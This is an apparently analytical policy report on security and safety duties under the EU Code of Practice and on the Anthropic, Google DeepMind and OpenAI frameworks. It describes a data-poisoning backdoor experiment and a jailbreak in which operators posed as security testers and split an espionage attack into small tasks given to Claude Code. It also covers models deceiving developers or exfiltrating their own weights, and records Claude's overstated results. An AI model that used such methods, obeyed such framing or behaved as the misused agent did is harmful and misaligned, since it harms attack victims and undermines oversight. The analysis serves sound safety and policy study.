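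A Signatory that implements everything in Appendix 4 may therefore still not meet its Security Goal. If ten professionals could break in through a supplier's software, the Signatory would need a measure against this even though the appendix does not mention suppliers. RAND's list is not the legal test either. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the Code mentions the report only as an example of guidance that Signatories can compare their mitigations with.

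### How the drafts changed the required level

The first draft of the Code dealt with safety and security mitigations in a single measure. The second draft, whose consultation closed in January 2025, separated them. For security, it would have required signatories to withstand well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged signatories that expected state attackers to aim for SL4 or above.

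That draft also had numerical indicators, including a target that 100% of copies of unreleased weights have the required protection. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed such indicators and told readers not to expect them in the final version.

The third draft of the Code probably kept SL3. METR (2025) provides a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the final Code, and says that an older version of the template followed the third draft. The *Safety & Security Framework*, apparently this older version, requires security mitigations that meet at least the "RAND SL3" security goal. A goal leaves a company more freedom than a benchmark because it specifies which attackers to stop, not which measures to use.

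In the final Code, the requirement no longer mentions SL3, but the drafters moved the description of the same attacker into the glossary. The minimum protection required against outside attackers is therefore essentially unchanged.

The final wording is stricter on state attackers than the second draft. A Signatory that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service must include it in its Security Goal, whereas the draft only encouraged stronger protection. But each company decides for itself what it expects, which weakens the rule. A company that has kept quiet about foreign spies would find it easier to justify leaving them out than one that has warned about them publicly. This is a large gap, because RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out SL4 operations more than 100 times a year.

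The drafters also narrowed what the detailed measures protect. The second draft covered both the weights and unreleased algorithmic insights, meaning unpublished methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. Most of the specific measures in the final Appendix 4 cover only the weights, although recital 115 of the Act lists algorithms among the things to secure.

A practical argument for the narrower list is that a register of every copy makes sense for weights, but no company could keep one for ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a method is usually spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can sometimes pass it on in a short conversation. The later RAND report still proposes five security levels for such insights, so the difficulty of tracking them does not justify ignoring them.

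### One decision about risk

Commitment 4 joins the two kinds of mitigation. It requires an acceptance determination, in which the Signatory decides whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. The Signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they are.

The provider first defines risk tiers by what a model can do. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model gives substantial help to someone without specialist training. The provider's framework must describe in general terms which safety and security mitigations each tier would require. When the provider assesses a model, it adds a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that someone will get round the mitigations or switch them off.

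If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must take measures before continuing. It can hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and it can add safety mitigations, security mitigations or both. It must then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable.

The choice between safety and security mitigations depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose a provider will accept at most a 2 in 10,000 chance each year that its model contributes to a biological attack. Suppose it also estimates the chance at 5 in 10,000 through customers' accounts and 1 in 10,000 through theft of the model, for a total of about 6 in 10,000. Eliminating theft would leave 5 in 10,000, which is still too high. Better filters that reduced the risk from customers to 0.8 in 10,000 would bring the total to about 1.8 in 10,000, which is acceptable without any further security.

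Now suppose the company gives the same model only to a few dozen of its own researchers. The risk from users might fall to 0.2, while the risk from theft might be 3, because the weights are as valuable as before and the company has not yet built its defences. Better filters could do little to reduce this total of 3.2, but protection that cut the risk from theft to 1 would bring it down to 1.2.

The Code also accepts qualitative estimates, and few companies could defend figures this precise. But the example shows how making a single determination could lead a provider to judge the risk from theft by testing the model behind its filters. Those tests measure only the risk from customers. To estimate the risk from theft, a provider has to consider what the model can do without its filters or trained refusals. Measure 7.3 helps by requiring providers to compare the risk with the mitigations in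 place against the risk when evaluators draw out the model's full capabilities.

A provider also cannot freely exchange one kind of mitigation for the other. Unless its model is exempt from Commitment 6, its Security Goal must cover the ten professionals, however good its filters are. Commitment 5 has no comparable minimum, so a provider whose model never leaves a small, well-guarded research group might reasonably need few of the filters it would use for a public chatbot.

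### Inspecting the training data under three provisions

The Code treats inspecting training data as a way to gather information in Measure 3.1, a safety mitigation in Measure 5.1 and a security mitigation in Appendix 4.4. A provider could use one scanning program for all three purposes, but it would look for different things for each.

If a provider scans text collected from the web and finds 300 pages in which the same odd phrase comes just before a string of nonsense, the finding is information for the risk analysis under Measure 3.1, which gives reviews for signs of poisoning or tampering as an example. The provider would ask whether other data sets contain the phrase and whether earlier models have learned from it.

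Under Measure 5.1, the provider would remove the pages, as it would any text likely to give the model undesirable tendencies. This makes sense even if nobody planted the text. For example, a provider may reasonably filter out a legitimate textbook that contains instructions for growing a pathogen.

Appendix 4.4 requires checks for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk that someone sabotages the model's training or use. It matters how the pages got into the data. If the provider's collection program found them on public websites, an outsider may have planted them without entering the company's systems. If they appear in the stored data but not in the original collection, someone inside the company or an intruder may have added them. The provider can't tell which happened from the text of the pages, so it needs records of who changed the files and a protected copy of the original for comparison.

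Appendix 4.4 is a poor fit for an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages, because its heading is insider threats and the outsider has no access inside the company. A provider could still name such a person as an expected attacker in its Security Goal. Measures 3.1 and 5.1 fit the problem better, since neither depends on who wrote the text.

The classification also affects how much freedom the provider has. Measures 3.1 and 5.1 mention reviewing and filtering the data only as examples. The check in Appendix 4.4 is part of the required list, and a provider that skips it must reduce the risk of sabotage in some other way. But a model exempt from Commitment 6 is also exempt from this check, even though poisoned data can affect a less capable model as easily as a leading one.

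An experiment published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this problem is more than theoretical. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random text. They then tested whether the finished model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

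The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably with 100. About the same number was enough for the largest model as for the smallest, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

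The result makes it much harder to rely on a data set's size as protection. Anyone can write 250 web pages, and a random sample of the data would almost certainly miss them, so a provider has to look for suspicious patterns across the whole collection.

The experiment's implications for systemic risk are less clear. Gibberish is a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They did not establish that so few poisoned pages could make a model drop its safeguards on weapons when it sees a secret phrase, which would be far more dangerous. Their largest model was also small compared with frontier models, and an attacker would still have to get the pages into the data that a provider selects. The experiment is a strong reason to check training data, though it is weak evidence that anyone could poison a frontier model in a way that matters for public safety.

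### Does Commitment 6 cover tampering?

The opening sentence of Commitment 6 covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, but not unauthorised changes such as poisoning. Someone who alters a model in place neither steals nor releases it. Google's framework and California's SB 53 both expressly mention modification of weights.

For weights and training data, Appendix 4 largely closes this gap. It requires checks for tampering with the data, and background checks on people who could obtain "read or write access" to unreleased weights. Covering write access makes sense mainly as protection against people altering the weights, since copying them takes only read access. The second draft's narrower measure on insiders included background checks and staff training but no check for tampering, so the later addition of protection against sabotage seems deliberate.

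System prompts are a harder case. A system prompt is text that a provider gives a model before a conversation begins, for instance to set its tone or rule out certain subjects. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It said the change violated its internal policies and bypassed its review process for prompts.

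The Code appeared two months later, so xAI could not have broken it. If the same thing happened at a Signatory today, Commitment 6 would arguably apply. Appendix 4.4 covers sabotage of a model's "training and use", and a hostile change to its instructions by someone inside the company looks like sabotage of its use. The appendix is also a minimum, so a provider may need controls it does not list.

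The argument that the chapter does not cover the edited prompt is at least as strong. The only measure listed against sabotage is a check of the training data, which would not have found the edit. Most of the other specific measures protect the weights, which nobody touched. "Unauthorised access" may not fit either, because an employee can have permission to open a file and still break the rules by changing it. The chapter also concerns models rather than the products built with them, although a provider must include the system prompt in its report to the AI Office.

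A more basic obstacle is that Commitment 6 applies only to systemic risks. The closest systemic risk is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Grok had a large audience, but its answers were so clumsy and out of place that users noticed almost at once. The change to Grok therefore probably would not count, though a subtler one might.

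Someone with the same access could do more serious damage by disabling a safety mitigation. If a provider's system prompt includes an instruction not to help with weapons, the prompt is a safety mitigation, and deleting the instruction disables it. Commitment 5 then applies whether or not Commitment 6 does, because a Signatory has to consider how people might deactivate or subvert its safety mitigations. The best defence is still an ordinary security control that stops any one person from changing the prompt alone.

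RAND's security levels are of limited help because its report covers only the theft of weights, not data poisoning or the integrity of the model. But one SL3 measure, regularly comparing systems with a known good configuration, would reveal an altered prompt if the provider applied it to the file containing the prompt.

xAI's response combined both kinds of measure. It promised additional checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, which is a security control. It also announced a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed, which is monitoring of outputs and would count as a safety mitigation under the Code. Finally, it began to publish Grok's system prompts, so that outsiders could see the instructions and any later changes to them.

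## Anthropic's ASL-3 decision of May 2025 and the company frameworks that followed

On 22 May 2025, two months before the Code of Practice appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under two new ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard limited what customers could get from the model, and the security standard protected its weights from theft. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need either standard.

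### A threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic manages the most severe risks under a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The version in force at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set capability thresholds at which a model needed a higher level.

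The threshold in this case concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company decided to give its next, most advanced model ASL-3 protections whether or not it had found them necessary. The previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but it had improved on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for parts of making a weapon. Anthropic wanted the stronger protections ready before it needed them, and it expected the early versions to need correction.

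Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, including tests about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. On release day, Anthropic was still evaluating whether it had, and said it might return the model to ASL-2. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, stayed at ASL-2.

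Anthropic was sensible to act without proof, because tests take longer to interpret as a model gets closer to a threshold. A company that waits for proof may by then have been selling access to a dangerous model for months.

### What the deployment standard contained

The deployment standard required Opus 4 to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past both a model's trained refusals and the filters around it. Biosecurity experts had told the company that making a weapon takes a long time and often fails, so a model would help mostly through repeated conversations. Anthropic was less concerned about single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

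The central measure was a set of classifiers, which are language models that filter Claude's inputs and outputs and can block an answer as Claude produces it. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted possible requests into prohibited uses, acceptable uses close to the prohibited ones, and clearly acceptable uses. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

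Other measures dealt with jailbreaks that got through. Slower monitoring programs searched past conversations, a bug bounty paid outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks, and contractors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Once Anthropic knew of a jailbreak, it could use a language model to write many variations, then train a classifier to block them. It aimed to do this within days or weeks, depending on the threat. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

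### What the security standard contained

The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company introduced more than 100 new controls. Many were ordinary good practice, such as letting only approved software run on staff laptops and requiring extra reviews for changes to important code.

Anthropic also used a less common control, which limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. A thief could copy them in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the system let out only one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected later limits to be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

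Another control required any employee who wanted access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission expired automatically. An intruder who took over one employee's account would therefore probably not get the weights.

In its policy, Anthropic had expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security. It reported 5.2%, which only just meets that expectation even though it includes "security-adjacent roles".

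The standard did not cover every attacker.

| Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and employees working for a foreign state |

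Anthropic excluded the strongest outside attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. This is reasonable for this threshold, since a government with its own weapons laboratory gains little from a model whose main danger is that it can make an amateur competent. It is a poor reason to leave the weights open to that government for other purposes, but the ASL-3 standard dealt only with the risks the policy had identified.

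### The change eight days before activation

Anthropic widened the exclusion for employees on 14 May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force since 31 March, had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

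The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill. A junior engineer who can request access to systems that process the weights counts as a sophisticated insider, while a brilliant hacker on staff without such access counts as a basic one. The revised standard therefore covered basic insiders but excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights.

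It is also unclear how many people the exclusion covers. The definition does not specify what counts as a system that processes model weights, and Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' computers. On a broad reading, some of those companies' engineers might count as sophisticated insiders too.

The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025).

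Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons scenarios that worried the company involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk. The same security standard also applied to a threshold for automating AI research, where the company said the danger was generally a model sabotaging work from inside, which does not require theft.

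The argument about weapons is stronger than it first looks. Suppose 300 people could get access, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft would be about 3% a year. Most thieves would probably sell the model or keep it to themselves. If one in ten published it, the chance of an unguarded model becoming available to everyone this way would be about 0.3% a year. Anthropic could reasonably think a widely shared jailbreak is much more likely.

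But Anthropic's explanation does not address how long each kind of harm would last. Anthropic hoped to block a jailbreak within weeks, while a published copy of the weights would stay available indefinitely. A rare event with permanent effects can matter more than a common one that the company can fix.

Two-party approval still protected the weights from staff after the change, so a dishonest engineer had to deceive or recruit a colleague. But Anthropic no longer had to show that such controls were good enough against that engineer.

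Greenblatt's complaint about the process seems right even if Anthropic's reasons are sound. Those reasons were not specific to May, so the company could have given them when it revised the policy in March. A standard is much less useful as a promise if the company can relax it in the week before it has to comply. The timing does not prove his claim about the motive, though, and the activation report stated the new exclusions openly.

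The Code of Practice, which Anthropic has since signed, has no comparable exclusion for insiders. A company whose Security Goal was limited to the attackers covered by the 2025 standard would probably fall short of Commitment 6, however well it defended against them.

### Meeting one standard and missing the other

A single finding about biology led Anthropic to activate both its ASL-3 deployment standard and its ASL-3 security standard, because a weapon maker could get the same knowledge through an account or from a stolen copy of the model. The two standards otherwise had little in common.

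The security and deployment standards worked separately. The footnote of 14 May reduced the security requirements but did not change how the model handled customers' questions about viruses. Likewise, a new universal jailbreak could have put Anthropic in breach of the deployment standard even while its weights remained secure.

The two standards are not wholly independent, however, because the deployment standard depends on the weights staying under Anthropic's control. Anthropic acknowledged that its jailbreak tests might be impossible to pass if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without supervision. The security standard does not depend on good classifiers in the same way, since a customer who jailbreaks a model gets a harmful answer and not a copy of the weights.

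The two standards also differed in scope. Classifiers trained on biology do not cover radiological weapons until someone extends them, whereas securing the model weights protects against any use a thief might intend.

### What Anthropic kept and dropped in 2026

Anthropic's old policy committed it to stop if it could not put the required safety and security mitigations in place before a model reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

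Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is serious, but any company can use it to justify any release. Anthropic said in the policy that the situation had not yet arisen.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The footnote of May 2025 supports this point, because it shows that Anthropic could edit the content of even a firm commitment.

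Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still treats misuse and theft of model weights together. For models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that a developer show that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones and "a number of noteworthy security controls". The description of the security controls is vague, but the company also promises that its measures will stay at least as robust over time.

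Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the industry differ more for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. For itself, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which should stop most state operations, but its plan does not commit it to that level. Under the old approach, once a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet a specified security standard before going on.

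Anthropic also stopped writing lists of required controls for future models, which it had found too rigid. It now uses the term ASL only for protections that already exist. Instead of following a list, a developer is expected to argue that the remaining risk from particular kinds of attacker is acceptable. This can produce better protection than a checklist, because the developer has to address the weakest point in its defences. But outsiders will find it harder to tell when a company has failed to do what its argument relies on than when it has missed an item on a list.

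The policy has added public reporting in return. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes its mitigations in security, deployment and alignment (whether a model's own goals and behaviour are acceptable). A separate roadmap sets goals that the company calls public targets rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The company built an automated system for this, compared the results with bounties it had run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. This is a substantial improvement in testing its chemical and biological classifiers, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

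Security and openness can also conflict within the company. Before July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to give all regular staff the unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 narrows this requirement to at least 200 employees, because some information important to the risk assessment is too sensitive to circulate more widely. Limiting access reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer people can notice if the assessment is wrong.

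### The research threshold of November 2026

A harder case for the new approach soon arose under the policy's threshold for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and other unpublished data. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as its second author, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures. Most of the relevant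 researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain, according to a report on that model dated 9 November.

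In May 2025, Anthropic activated two standards because of doubt about a threshold. In November 2026, it determined that it had met a threshold, which led to a programme of work under its policy. The company plans ambitious security research, better jailbreak testing and systematic assessments of its models' behaviour. It also plans to log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models, so the same records would serve both security and safety.

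The industry recommendations for this threshold are much stricter. They include security at about SL4 and protection against malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive. Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover threats from employees with access. The company now thinks developers of more powerful models should defend against such threats, but does not promise to do so alone.

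The policy sets firmer duties for models that cross the research threshold, which it calls "highly capable." A heavily redacted Risk Report on such a model needs an outside review. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These duties may not apply yet, because the November determination is based on future models. Zinner reports that the company was still evaluating the implications.

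### Google DeepMind and OpenAI divide the work differently

Google DeepMind also pairs security measures with deployment mitigations, but it judges each in a different way. Its framework recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each critical capability level. The September 2025 version recommends about SL2 for a model that gives significant help with CBRN weapons and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. For deployment mitigations, the company writes a safety case rather than using a scale. The safety case is a structured argument that the measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body reviews it before general release.

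A model can need modest protection against theft and very strong protection against misuse, or the reverse. SL2 is below the Code's minimum, which is protection against about ten professional attackers, so the recommended level may be too low for Google's models in Europe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has three groups of measures: safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend), and security controls. A model with "High" capability in biology needs security controls and, before release, safeguards against malicious users. For "High" capability in improving AI itself, the framework requires only security controls.

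The group for misaligned models spans two of the Code's commitments. Training a model not to deceive its developers is a safety mitigation under Commitment 5, while preventing it from copying its own weights out of the company falls under Commitment 6.

OpenAI began to rewrite its safety framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

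The most important practical change is that OpenAI now reviews a model at each stage of its development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) distinguishes research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what the model can reach. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the sandboxes. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

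| Framework | Trigger | Safety measures | Security measures | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out significant CBRN help to people with basic training | Classifiers, monitoring, bug bounty, rapid response to jailbreaks | ASL-3 controls on the weights, with strong states and staff with access out of scope | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
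| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research | ASL-3 protections or better for weapons; monitoring and assessment of the model's behaviour | ASL-3 or better for weapons; security research for automated research; SL4 only as an industry recommendation | The same two people; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases |
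| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability level | Deployment mitigations, with a safety case | A recommended level on RAND's scale | Corporate governance bodies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model | Security controls | Company leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
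| OpenAI, November 2026 | Each move from research to internal use to release | Alignment requirements, monitoring, system-level controls | Sandboxes and training without internet access | A safety review at each stage, with possible review by the advisory group and oversight by a board committee |

All three companies decide for themselves whether their measures are enough. Anthropic goes furthest in involving others. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, as METR did over the research threshold, but they cannot stop a release. OpenAI says only that its advisory group "may" review a determination, so it is unclear who would notice if a model moved to the next stage with good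 filters and poor security.

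## Jailbreaks and the espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In mid-September 2025, less than four months after activating its ASL-3 classifiers, Anthropic discovered that a group of customers was using Claude to break into company and government computers. The classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, did not address hacking.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which the company named GTG-1002, ran the campaign. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which the model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next with little human input. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.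 Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

### What the model did and how Anthropic noticed

Human operators chose the targets. Claude then surveyed each organisation's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from surveying systems to breaking in, and to decide which data to take.

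In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. The group mostly used open-source tools that professional security testers also use, and built its own software to connect them to Claude and keep track of the operation.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the refusals through what Anthropic calls jailbreaking. They posed as employees of a legitimate security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

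The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged unusual patterns typical of automated chains of tasks. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early.

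### How much of the account to believe

Anthropic's most quoted claim is that the model did 80–90% of the work. Its full report applies this figure to "tactical" work, while its shorter summary applies it to the whole campaign. The summary's claim is much stronger, because a campaign also includes choosing the targets and building the software that runs the attack.

The percentage also depends on whether one counts working time or important decisions. In the example above, Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work by time, depending on which ends of the ranges one uses. The humans' share of the important decisions was far larger than their share of the time, since they made perhaps four to six critical ones in each campaign.

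Researchers who spoke to Live Science were divided. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to accept and described the operation as a hybrid, with people supervising the critical steps. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the story was plausible but probably overstated, and pointed out that state-backed groups have automated parts of their work for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI largely coordinated them.

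Claude's mistakes support the sceptics' doubts about its autonomy. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's summary also overstated the speed of the requests. It first described thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

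The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun accusing the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. His accusation about motive does not show whether the campaign took place, but outsiders had little to check because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish its evidence for blaming China. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) called the incident consequential for American security and asked the company to testify. The committee relied on Anthropic's own findings, so its letter does not independently confirm them.

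Anthropic disclosed more the following year in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that one case involved a Russia-linked group that targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. This time Anthropic published technical traces that security teams can look for in their own systems. It still gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse, so it is impossible to work out how often its safeguards fail.

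Even by the sceptics' account, Claude gave substantial help to people it should have refused. Whether it did 50% or 90% of the work matters for predicting future attacks, but much less for deciding which safeguard failed.

### A safety failure or a security failure?

The attackers used Claude Code as customers, and Anthropic reported no theft of its weights and no intrusion into its network. Every security control in Appendix 4 of the Code of Practice could therefore have worked perfectly without slowing them down.

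The espionage campaign was a security failure under Lin and colleagues' definition, which depends on intent, because the attackers meant harm. It was a safety failure under Khlaaf's definition, which depends on the direction of harm, because the harm went from the model to outsiders. The Code classifies measures by function, and the measure that failed was the model's trained refusal, which is a safety mitigation. The victims' cybersecurity also failed, but Article 55 does not require a model's provider to secure other companies' networks.

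It is most useful to call the campaign a safety failure, because Anthropic had to fix its detection of hostile customers. That work still requires people with a security background. Anthropic is organised accordingly, with the threat intelligence team that investigated the campaign inside the department responsible for safeguards against misuse.

The failure was also partial, because monitoring, itself a safety mitigation, caught the campaign, though only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaking but doesn't require them to stop every attempt, so one successful jailbreak does not prove a breach of the Code. The AI Office would want to know how much harm the mitigations were supposed to prevent and whether the provider had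 tested them against this kind of attacker.

The classification does not change the reporting deadline, because Measure 9.3 classes both the theft of weights and cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches. A Signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It is unclear whether this deadline applied to the GTG-1002 campaign, because older models have until 2027 to comply with the Act and Anthropic's report does not specify which Claude model the group used.

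### Does a jailbreak count as a cybersecurity problem under the Act?

The Code's treatment of jailbreaks is hard to reconcile with Recital 115 of the Act, which, in the European Commission's edition, mentions "circumvention of safety measures" among the things cybersecurity protection should take into account. A jailbreak circumvents a safety measure in the ordinary sense of the words. But the Code deals with jailbreaks under Measure 5.1, on safety, while Commitment 6, on security, covers only unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

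One way to reconcile them is to read the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) as covering jailbreaks, and Commitment 5 as the way the Code fulfils that part of the duty. The Act doesn't require the Code to have exactly one commitment for each duty, and Commitment 5 cites Article 55(1) as a whole. On 1 August 2025 the Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. If those obligations include cybersecurity protection against jailbreaks, Commitment 5 is the obvious place to find it in the Code.

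The Act's wording also gives this reading some support. Recital 115 connects cybersecurity with risks from "malicious use or attacks", and GTG-1002 used its accounts maliciously. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 76*, which reproduces another recital of the Act, describes cybersecurity as making AI systems resilient against attempts to alter their use or behaviour. But that recital concerns AI systems and the malicious third parties who exploit them, and a customer who deceives a model to get what he wants is not obviously a third party.

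On the opposite reading, Commitment 6 is narrower than the recital, which is legally acceptable because recitals do not bind. Point (d) requires protection only for the model and its physical infrastructure. A jailbreak changes neither, and the next customer gets the same model with the same weights. Jailbreaks would then fall under point (b), the general duty to mitigate systemic risks, so leaving them out of Commitment 6 would create no gap in protection.

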